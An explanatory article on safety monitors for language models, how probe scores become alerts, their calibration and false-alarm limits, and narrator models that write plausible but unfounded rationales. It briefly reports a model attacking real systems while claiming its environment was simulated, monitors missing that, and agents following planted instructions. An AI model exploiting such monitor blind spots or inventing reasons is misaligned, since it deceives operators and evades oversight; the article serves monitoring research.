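# Language models as narrators of safety monitor alerts: unfounded explanations and operator trust

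## How a monitor's score becomes a written alert

A safety monitor checks a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and returns a score for some kind of risk. Companies that run large chat models use monitors to look for requests about weapons, hacking or fraud because there are far too many conversations for people to read. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. When it passes a set limit, the system may cut an answer short, send the conversation to a second monitor, or send it to a person for review.

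The operator who receives a monitor's score has to decide what to do about the case, and the number alone is little help. One remedy is to have a language model write a few sentences to go with it. A language model in this role is a narrator, and the reasons it gives for the score are its rationale. A narrator can write a fluent rationale even without access to what produced the score. Researchers have studied single links in this chain, from score to narrator to text to operator, much more than the whole chain.

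In a hypothetical case, a chemistry teacher who is arranging a school stockroom asks a chat assistant which acids to keep away from which oxidisers, what needs a ventilated cabinet, and how long an opened bottle lasts. A monitor for chemical weapons content gives the conversation a score of 0.93. Below the score, the operator reads that the user "asks about incompatible reagents and long-term storage, which is consistent with stockpiling precursors". The description of the question is accurate, but the remark about stockpiling reads like a finding, and nothing so far shows that it has any connection with the score.

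### From activations to a flag

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which the later layers use in working out what comes next. Call one such list h. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on these lists, and the simplest sort, the linear probe, does its whole computation in one line:

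score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and w · h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The constant b shifts the result up or down. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1; for the teacher's score of 0.93, the number inside the brackets was about 2.59. To find w and b, developers collect conversations labeled harmful or harmless, run the model on them, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

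Each token in a conversation has its own list h, and designs differ in how they combine these lists. The simplest design averages over all tokens. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead joined the activations of every layer. During training, they averaged the results over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one token with an extreme value could not cause a whole text to be flagged. These designs are attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and so need little extra computation. In the paper's worked example, a probe over 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

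This efficient design makes the score hard to explain. In the worked example, the score for each token is a sum of about 188,000 products, none of them named for a concept such as "precursor" or "intent". The training labels gave no reasons either, only a degree of harmfulness for each whole exchange, which in Cunningham and colleagues' case came from another classifier. A probe therefore contains no written explanation that a narrator could retrieve and pass on.

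A text classifier does the same job by reading the words. It is often a language model itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Some text classifiers return only a verdict, while others produce a number. One way to get a number is to give the model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation dangerous and the other calling it harmless, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

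Someone has to choose a threshold. A score that passes it raises a flag, and a flag that is shown to a person is an alert. The teacher's question, which scored 0.93, raises a flag if the threshold is 0.90 but not if it is 0.95. That score does not necessarily mean a 93 per cent chance of harm.

### Where monitors run and who sees their flags

Probes have moved from research into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini models. Its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Cyber misuse is hard to monitor because harmful prompts closely resemble useful defensive ones. The paper's test data included harmless questions about how a well-known data breach had worked.

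Much of their paper covers how to handle prompts for which a probe's score is inconclusive. They set two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. It sends prompts that score in between to a language model, whose classification is final. Sending about 8 per cent of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

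When the probe's score passes a threshold, Anthropic's system sends the exchange to a classifier, a fine-tuned Claude model, and combines the two results with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this escalation to referring a request to a manager. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated roughly 5.5 per cent of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged. The rules behind these classifiers allow help with college chemistry homework but prohibit help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so it could plausibly escalate a teacher's question about reagents by mistake.

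OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI built the cyber safeguards of its later GPT-6 Astra on that work.

These cascades complicate the narrator's task, because the final score may come from two sources. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe a research system of this kind in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained a probe on one layer of the open model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the median to a language model as the uncertain cases, and averaged the two scores. The combination mostly beat either part alone, but it only roughly matched the accuracy of the strongest language model they tried, using a fraction of the compute. If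 the probe gives the teacher 0.93 and the language model gives 0.35, the average is 0.64, and a rationale that explains only the language model's score leaves out the probe score that raised the average.

So far the flags have gone to other machines or straight to a refusal. For prose written for people, the best-documented example comes from Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a post of February 2025 from Anthropic. Claude had just gained the ability to operate a computer, and some abuses, such as a click farm that defrauds advertisers, look innocent one click at a time. Their system works in two stages:

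1. A language model reads a single interaction, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and condenses it to a few hundred tokens on the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. A language model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, and writes a report that breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. It also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether the report goes to a reviewer.

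The reviewer reads the second-stage report first and, if they agree that it points to a possible violation, opens the cited prompts and a random sample of others. Anthropic staff also compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions, and rated 96 per cent of them accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough to judge harm. These are good results for descriptive summaries, but they do not cover the second-stage reports, which contain more inference and which Sumers and colleagues acknowledge are harder to grade. Because the reviewer starts with the report, they will check the evidence if it wrongly makes a user look dangerous, but may stop there if it wrongly makes a user look harmless.

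Anthropic's 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar filtering process for monitors that scan the work of AI agents inside the company. For one monitor, a second stage discards 95 per cent of the initial flags, and around 30 transcript summaries a week then reach a researcher. Two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted computing jobs en masse were flagged at the first stage but filtered out before reaching a researcher. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet during tests, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out.

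In other settings, a person gets involved after the machine has acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The recipient must work out what the model was doing and whether the classifier was right, and people err both by accepting incorrect flags and by dismissing correct ones. In the same post, Anthropic reports that its reviewers had dismissed some flags on faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer than they should have been.

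### What the narrator has to work with

Narrators differ most in what they receive, and the differences decide what they could possibly know about a score.

In the simplest setup, a language model receives only the text and the score, and has to explain the alert. In the teacher's case, it would receive the stockroom question and "0.93, weapons probe". It can describe the question well, but all it has from the probe is a high score. Any explanation it gives for the score is therefore a guess based on what weapons monitors are generally supposed to look for.

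A second arrangement adds feature attributions, which are numbers that divide the score among parts of the input. McKenzie and colleagues did something similar for one of their probes by plotting the probe's attention to each token and how strongly that token pointed towards high stakes. In one example, both values were high for "money" and "launder". For the teacher's question, such figures might show that "oxidisers" contributed most to the score. The narrator would still have to turn a list of weighted words into sentences, and could add a motive in doing so.

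The narrator can instead receive the monitored model's activations, the same h that the probe reads. An ordinary language model cannot take another model's internal numbers as input and describe them, so researchers adapt or train one to do this, called an activation verbalizer. Its description of the activations can be correct and still miss the part that moved the score, because h contains much more than what w picks out.

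In the last arrangement, the monitor is a language model that explains its own verdict, so in principle there is no gap between monitor and narrator. The model would read the stockroom question alongside a written policy, answer "harmful" or "harmless", and give its reasons, with no probe involved. Anthropic has read a number of its internal monitors' reasoning traces and believes they are reasonably faithful, but that is an impression from reading. Testing is needed to establish whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that determined its verdict. The hierarchical summarizer is closest to this arrangement because it both writes the report and assigns the level of harm, with no outside score to explain.

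### Why it fired, and whether the case is harmful

A rationale's faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the score. Its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse. An operator can judge plausibility by reading the rationale, but judging faithfulness requires access to the monitor or an experiment on it.

In a small experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had gone out through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was very wrong. The probe classed the message as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". A faithful rationale would therefore attribute the high-stakes classification to that word. A narrator that saw only the message and the score could easily write that misusing emergency exits endangers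 other people in a building. That explanation is sensible and reads well, but it has no demonstrated connection with why the probe fired.

The example also shows that a rationale can explain why the monitor fired or assess whether the case is harmful. The narrator's remark about exits is reasonable as an assessment of harm, but it misleads an operator who takes it as the reason the monitor fired. In the teacher's case, "consistent with stockpiling precursors" might be the narrator's own opinion of the question or a report of what the probe detected. If it is an opinion, the operator has only a high score and the suspicion of a narrator that had already seen that score. If the operator takes it for a report, the score seems to be backed by further evidence. On either reading, the specific claim of stockpiling is a confabulation, because nothing in the question or the score supports it.

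A faithful rationale can also mislead an operator. Anthropic tested a set of its newer monitors on transcripts of past security incidents and found that they would have missed one in which a model attacked real systems while asserting in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. The monitor had accepted that reasoning. If it had written that the environment was a simulation, it would have given its true reason for not raising an alert, and an operator who believed the explanation would have missed a real attack.

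## What a monitor's score does and does not say

The teacher's score of 0.93 looks like a 93 per cent chance of harm. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) explains that a linear probe ends in a sigmoid so that its output estimates the probability that a text is harmful. At best, the estimate holds for conversations that resemble the training examples and include the same proportion of harmful ones. Operators deal with other conversations, and usually a far smaller share of them are harmful.

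### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often harm occurs, so that 93 per cent of conversations scoring about 0.93 are harmful. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort conversations into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of harmful conversations, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of conversations in its bin. By convention, an error below 0.05 counts as good.

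A probe's scores can differ widely from the actual probabilities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that judge whether medical statements are correct. The average calibration error was 0.341 across 16 combinations of language model and writing style. Platt scaling, which refits the sigmoid on a separate set of labeled cases, reduced it to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05. The probes were still good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones.

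Even a perfectly calibrated probe gives wrong probabilities once the proportion of harmful cases changes. Suppose that half of the training conversations were harmful, and that 93 per cent of those scoring 0.93 were harmful. A harmful conversation was then 0.93/0.07, or about 13, times as likely to get this score as a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the score multiplies the prior odds of harm by that ratio. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to about 13 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.13 per cent.

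A developer who knows the true rate of harm can correct a monitor's scores for it, but the correction may not be enough. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of internal scores for harmful intent, found that a change in the type of text could make both calibration and thresholds unreliable even when the ranking remained reliable. Differences in the rate of harm explained only part of the shift in thresholds.

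### Precision when harm is rare

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. An operator looking at an alert needs to know the monitor's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on both the monitor and how common harmful cases are.

If a monitor screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and it catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it raises 80 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.8 per cent, so more than 99 of every 100 alerts concern someone who did nothing wrong. The flags are still useful, because a flagged conversation is about 79 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. For half of the monitor's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would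 have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.008 per cent.

With the same two rates, precision changes enormously as harm becomes rarer:

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent, as in a balanced test set | 98.8 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 87.4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44.7 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent, as in the example | 0.8 per cent |

For this reason, a precision figure is hard to interpret without the rate of harm used to calculate it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict another model's unethical behaviour, reports precision at an assumed rate of 8 per cent. None of the models it tested reached 70 per cent precision while catching at least three quarters of the bad cases, and 8 per cent is high for ordinary chat traffic.

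A monitor's false positive rate also depends on which harmless chats it is measured on. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1 per cent of one collection of harmless chats. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 per cent of a second collection. In the example above, a false positive rate of 3.6 per cent would reduce precision to about 0.2 per cent.

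Developers consider how rare harm is when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack as less than half as bad as a miss. The probe they selected flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts and 6.7 per cent of short lookalikes. A teacher's question about oxidisers is also a lookalike, so an overall false positive rate would probably make this alert seem more trustworthy than it is.

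### Ranking cases well and having a usable alarm

Papers on probes mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(harmful score > harmless score) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

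Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a developer halved every score, the teacher's 0.93 would become 0.465 and the AUROC would stay the same.

In practice, an alarm has one threshold, and people can review only a limited number of false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes under these conditions in four settings. One setting was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads tool output that contains planted instructions. The probes had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether it would carry out those instructions. Gao ran each case ten times and fixed the thresholds in advance on separate cases.

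A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5 per cent, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent acted unsafely. A probe that read only the last token had a lower AUROC, about 0.80, and detected two of them.

A monitor can rank cases well and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose that 7 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 93 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.93. But a threshold that allows only five false alarms must be higher than two of those seven scores, and therefore higher than every unsafe score, so the monitor catches nothing. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmless and unsafe cases, whereas a strict threshold depends almost entirely on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

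Gao's result needs some caution. Gao calculated the 0.922 over single attempts, but the 38 are whole cases, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Gao had also planned to require at least 40 unsafe cases, and says the test had too few.

The thresholds did not carry over reliably to new cases. With thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms, the last-token probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7 per cent), and a combined monitor that also used the text reached 20.0 per cent. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of a result as bad as the probe's would have been about 0.2 per cent.

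False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of steps, and the steps are independent, a harmless task of ten steps has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one flag, and a task of 20 steps has a 64 per cent chance. Steps in a real task are seldom independent, and without that assumption the rate for ten steps could lie anywhere between 5 and 50 per cent. Developers can find the actual rate only by counting how many whole harmless tasks are flagged. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm rate this way, as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags.

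Setting a strict threshold also requires a minimum number of harmless cases. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and wants at most 5 per cent of future harmless cases to exceed it. The threshold is too low only if all m scores fall in the lowest 95 per cent of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. For 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so the developer needs at least 59 cases (the probability is 0.0510 with 58 cases and 0.0485 with 59). Ten attempts at one task count as one independent case. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299 cases. Meeting either minimum does not guarantee that the monitor will detect any harmful cases.

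In a test with browser tasks, Gao had only 23 such cases. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao could not certify a threshold for either 5 or 10 per cent, so the monitor raised no alarms, and its false positive rate was zero only for that reason.

Activations did help in the other two settings. On the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, adding a probe to a text-only monitor raised detection from 38 to 64 per cent at the 5 per cent threshold. In the other setting, which involved predicting whether a model would refuse a request, adding a probe raised detection from 61 to 72 per cent. The gains were smaller at the 10 per cent threshold, where the confidence interval for the high-stakes gain included zero. Neither combination reached the 80 per cent detection that Gao had required. Still, these are large improvements at strict thresholds, and Gao does not conclude that activation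 monitors fail in general.

### Confidence scores from language models

Scores from monitors that are themselves language models have similar problems. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model chose whether to flag each item, and Hu used the probability it assigned to that choice as its confidence. Hu also tested four guard models, which are language models trained specifically to classify unsafe content.

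All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. Hu corrected much of this with temperature scaling, which divides the number inside the sigmoid by a constant fitted for each model. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the errors shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst calibrated model, a score of 0.93 would fall to about 0.57. The corrected score is still a probability for a test set in which half the items are harmful.

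Temperature scaling does not change a model's decisions or the order of its scores, so it cannot turn a poor moderator into a good one. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 per cent of harmless items and missed 8 per cent of harmful ones. Because it was only about 1.1 times as likely to flag a harmful item as a harmless one, an operator would learn almost nothing from its flags. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 per cent of harmless items but missed 54 per cent of harmful ones. Yet it was nearly the best calibrated of the six models, so good calibration does not show that a model catches most harm.

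Some of the behaviour depended on how the answers were labelled and had little to do with the content. In a follow-up with four models and three benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 combinations, the swap changed whether the model's errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. These ratings were better calibrated than the probabilities, but the probabilities better identified the items a model had got wrong.

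The guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models' average of 33 per cent, and were better calibrated on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. A low score from a guard model may just mean that its training did not cover the harm in question.

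### Correlated cues

A correlated cue is any property that tends to accompany harm in the training data and so can help a probe match its labels. A probe that depends on such a cue does well on similar data but fails when the cue appears without the harm.

For the chemistry teacher, the most likely cue is the topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five open models on harmful requests and everyday instructions, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one request was harmful and the other was legitimate work. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on broad test data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests but also wrongly flagged 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones.

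The probes still scored the harmful request higher than its partner in 83 to 93 per cent of pairs, but the scores overlapped so much across pairs that no single threshold worked well. For three of the models, Schwarz also trained probes on matched pairs, and these reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on pairs held out from training. The activations evidently contain the information needed to tell a teacher from a poisoner, at least as far as the wording of a request reveals it. Training on broad data may not have required a probe to use that information.

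A monitor's score can also depend on how a request is phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace the harmful part of each test request while keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". Probes that had classified more than 98 per cent of the original requests correctly recognised only 8 to 37 per cent of the altered ones as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased the altered requests to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to at least 82 per cent.

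Single words also affected the scores. The same probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test set full of questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Schwarz's main probes flagged no more than 1.2 per cent of that set. The two groups of probes differed in design, training data and threshold, and the gap between their results is a good reason not to assume that one monitor's weakness applies to another.

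Length can separate harmful from harmless text regardless of meaning. In the data that *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examined, harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654. Long prompts can also hide attacks. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that averages over all tokens, and it missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of attacks inside very long prompts.

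Format has also caused probes to misclassify prompts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. When a language model rewrote ordinary users' prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classed 94.5 per cent of them as tests. It classed none of the conversational test prompts as tests. Length did not explain the result, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the main training sets. Training on data in which format and purpose varied independently reduced the error on the rewritten prompts to 7.2 per cent.

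A comparison with meaningless text can expose this kind of mistake. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious instructions in screenshot banners, and it separated screenshots with such banners from clean ones almost perfectly. When they replaced the instructions with gibberish of the same length, font and colour, the probe scored the gibberish as highly as the real attacks (AUROC 0.489 between the two). It was somewhat better at ranking attacks above harmless instructions (0.718), so the meaning of the text may have played some part, but with only 20 attacks in the test, it is hard to say how much.

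In the teacher's case, the score would be 0.93 whether the probe had responded to the topic, the phrasing or something that nobody has tested.

### What the score alone supports

If a narrator also had the monitor's test results, it could report the false positive rate for a named kind of traffic, or the precision at an estimated rate of harm. With only the score, the monitor's name and its threshold, an honest sentence about the teacher's conversation could state that:

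- the chemical weapons probe gave the conversation a score of 0.93, which is above its threshold of 0.90;
- the probe ranks this conversation above any that it scored lower, for example one at 0.91;
- the score is not a 93 per cent chance of harm, and does not show how many such flags are correct;
- the score does not identify which words, topic or other feature of the conversation produced it;
- the score is not evidence of what the user intends to do.

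## How a narrator that sees only the text and the score supplies a reason

A narrator has to guess why the probe fired if it receives only the teacher's conversation, the probe's name and the score of 0.93.

### Why the rationale cannot identify the cause

Call the text x and the score s. The narrator has neither the activations nor the probe's weights, which together produced s. The consequence is easiest to see with two probes:

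1. Probe A responds to chemistry vocabulary and probe B to the phrasing of a request for instructions. Both give the teacher's conversation 0.93.
2. The narrator's prompt is identical in the two cases, down to the words "chemical weapons probe".
3. The narrator therefore writes the same rationale for both or, if it picks its words partly at random, draws from the same range of rationales with the same probabilities.
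4. A rationale that blames the vocabulary is right about A and wrong about B, and nothing in it tells the operator which probe is running.

Let M stand for the inner workings of the monitor and R for the rationale. The argument then says that R is conditionally independent of M, given the text and the score:

P(R | x, s, M) = P(R | x, s)

By Bayes' rule, P(M | x, s, R) = P(M | x, s). If an operator already knows as much about probes as the narrator does, the operator learns nothing about this probe from the rationale.

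A narrator with information about how Wang and colleagues' probes reacted to alarming words might name "oxidisers" as a likely cause, and this guess might often be right. But it would write the same explanation for a probe that gave the same score without reacting to that word.

The narrator's explanation stops being independent of the monitor when the narrator receives information specific to that monitor. The simplest example is documentation in the prompt. If it describes the probe's training data as weapons requests and everyday instructions, the narrator can warn that the probe may be responding to the topic. This warning is useful, but it does not show that the topic produced this particular score. For that, the narrator needs information about how the monitor handled this text, such as new scores after deleting a word, as McKenzie and colleagues did with "emergency".

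Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar argument about language models used to explain human choices. A system that predicts a choice and then gives a sensible reason for it will do well on tests of accuracy and plausibility, even if the reason played no part in the choice. Doing well on those tests therefore does not show that the system has explained the choice. Likewise, a probe may be accurate and the narrator's account of its alert convincing even though the stated reason is false.

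### Details that fit the flag

A request to explain a flag tells the narrator that there is something to find. Most conversations of any length contain a detail that will serve. For the teacher, a narrator could plausibly write the following:

| Sentence in the rationale | Kind of statement | How the operator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The user asks which acids to keep away from which oxidisers, and how long an opened bottle lasts." | Quoted fact | Read the conversation |
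| "The interest in shelf life suggests that the user intends to keep a supply." | Inference about the person | Find out more about the user |
| "This is consistent with stockpiling precursors." | Inference about the person | Find out more about the user |
| "The monitor responded to the combination of incompatible reagents and long-term storage." | Claim about the monitor | Score the text again without those parts |

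The narrator quotes the fact accurately but leaves out the question about which chemicals need a ventilated cabinet, which suggests that the conversation is about safe storage. If the score had been 0.04, the same narrator could have quoted that question and described keeping acids away from oxidisers as ordinary good practice. An operator who checks the quotation will find it correct and may then trust the rest of the explanation, including the claim about the monitor, which the operator cannot confirm from the conversation.

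Real alerts show the same pattern. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) describes SHIELD, a system in which a language model investigates suspected intrusions on a computer. In one case the model classed svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, as malicious. It cited encrypted connections to several outside addresses on port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic, and suggested that a suspicious document had started them. The connections were real, but the model wrongly treated them as abnormal. SHIELD's model had a wider task than a narrator because it was looking for attacks, but its list of indicators reads much like a narrator's.

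*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found this in a larger set of cases. When models correctly identified an attack, their explanations mostly captured its main steps without adding false details. But they also flagged a lot of harmless activity, citing unusual file or process names and high volumes of activity. An operator who has seen the good explanations has some reason to trust the next one, even though it may be about a false alarm.

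### Explaining answers that are wrong

The most direct test of a narrator is to give it a wrong answer and ask for reasons. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*. They took 500 common-sense multiple-choice questions, chose a "second-best" answer to each that was only slightly worse than the correct one, and told language models to convince an audience that this answer was definitely right. When the question was what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 wrote in support of "trouble" that governments face many conflicts and challenges that get in the way of decisions.

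Three annotators rated each explanation. They also rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after they read the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5 each time. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The starting averages differed by up to 0.78 for what appear to be the same answers, which is more than any model's explanations added, so the annotators were a considerable source of variation. The study did not test an empty explanation, which might also have raised the ratings a little.

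The annotators gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. The models had mostly defended wrong answers with true statements. Ajwani and colleagues had another model look for persuasive techniques in GPT-4's explanations. It found selective use of evidence in 79 per cent of them and comparisons that favoured the chosen answer in 90 per cent. An operator who checks a rationale only for factual errors would miss most of these techniques.

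These prompts were stricter than a narrator's would be. They forbade the models to admit that any other answer was possible, though Ajwani and colleagues report that other wordings had a similar effect as long as they told the model to convince. A narrator told only to explain an alert has more freedom, but it still starts from a conclusion it did not reach itself. It has to argue for that conclusion unless its instructions allow it to reply that it sees nothing wrong.

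Later work has found similar effects when the model was not told to persuade. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive when the answer was wrong. In the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. The participants could not check the answers, just as an operator cannot check a claim about a monitor.

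### How a supplied verdict changes the reading

So far the narrator has accepted the flag because its task required it to, but a supplied verdict can also change a model's conclusion when it is asked to judge for itself. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a person's estimate moves towards a number or judgment they have already seen. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, with large differences between models.

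The experiment most similar to a safety alert comes from computer security. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether 870 pieces of C and C++ code contained security flaws. Half were flawed and half were repaired versions. The prompt stated that an "automated security analysis" had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE, and every piece appeared with both labels. Llama 3.3 flagged 41 percentage points more of the flawed code when the label was VULNERABLE than when it was SAFE, but also 45 points more of the repaired code. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 28 and 32 points. GPT-5.2 flagged about 10 points less of both when the label was VULNERABLE.

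Shahriar and colleagues also varied the supposed author of the code and the wording of the task. Across all three kinds of cue, each one-point rise in correct flags came with a 0.994-point rise in false flags. The cues changed how often models flagged code but barely improved their ability to tell flawed code from sound code.

The study also examined GPT-5.2's reasons in the nine cases where it changed its verdict on flawed code from safe to vulnerable when the prompt credited the code to a senior security engineer. The new verdict was correct each time, but GPT-5.2 identified the real flaw in only two cases, was partly right in two more and was clearly wrong in five. In one of those five, the program could crash on duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a memory fault that did not exist. Nine cases are few, and the prompt limited explanations to ten words. Still, they show that a correct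 flag can come with an invented reason. An operator who checks only whether the flag was right would not notice this.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 441 real messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. Each message had a human label, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of these errors when it saw only the message, and 11.3 per cent when the prompt also contained the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label themselves. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167 (10.2 per cent). The prompts with labels also described the message as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the label may not account for the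 whole effect.

An instruction to disregard the earlier label helped here. Only 7 of 163 correct judgments changed to the wrong label, and overall accuracy was the same with and without the earlier label. But when GPT-4.1 scored a piece of writing from 0 to 5, a similar instruction did not reduce the total effect of showing it an earlier score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that effect.

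An irrelevant label can change a model's explanation without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) call a judge cue-invariant if both its decision and its explanation stay the same when only such a label changes. They showed five small open models two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. The labels were true, swapped or meaningless. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43 per cent of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25 to 35 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's used language that matched the label. The figure for each of the other three models was about 10 per cent or less. They measured the match automatically and give no confidence intervals. If the result carries over to alerts, a narrator could describe a conversation in more alarming terms after seeing a score of 0.93,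 even if the score did not change its judgment.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They also had models audit code, but the notes in their prompts included specific claims, some of them false. A false alarm might be a note that a particular line lacked a check it actually had. Deepseek-chat disputed these false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers, and it judged the repaired code more accurately with them than with true notes about the same operations (79 against 67 per cent). False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. False assurances that a missing check was present did more harm, lowering the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points.

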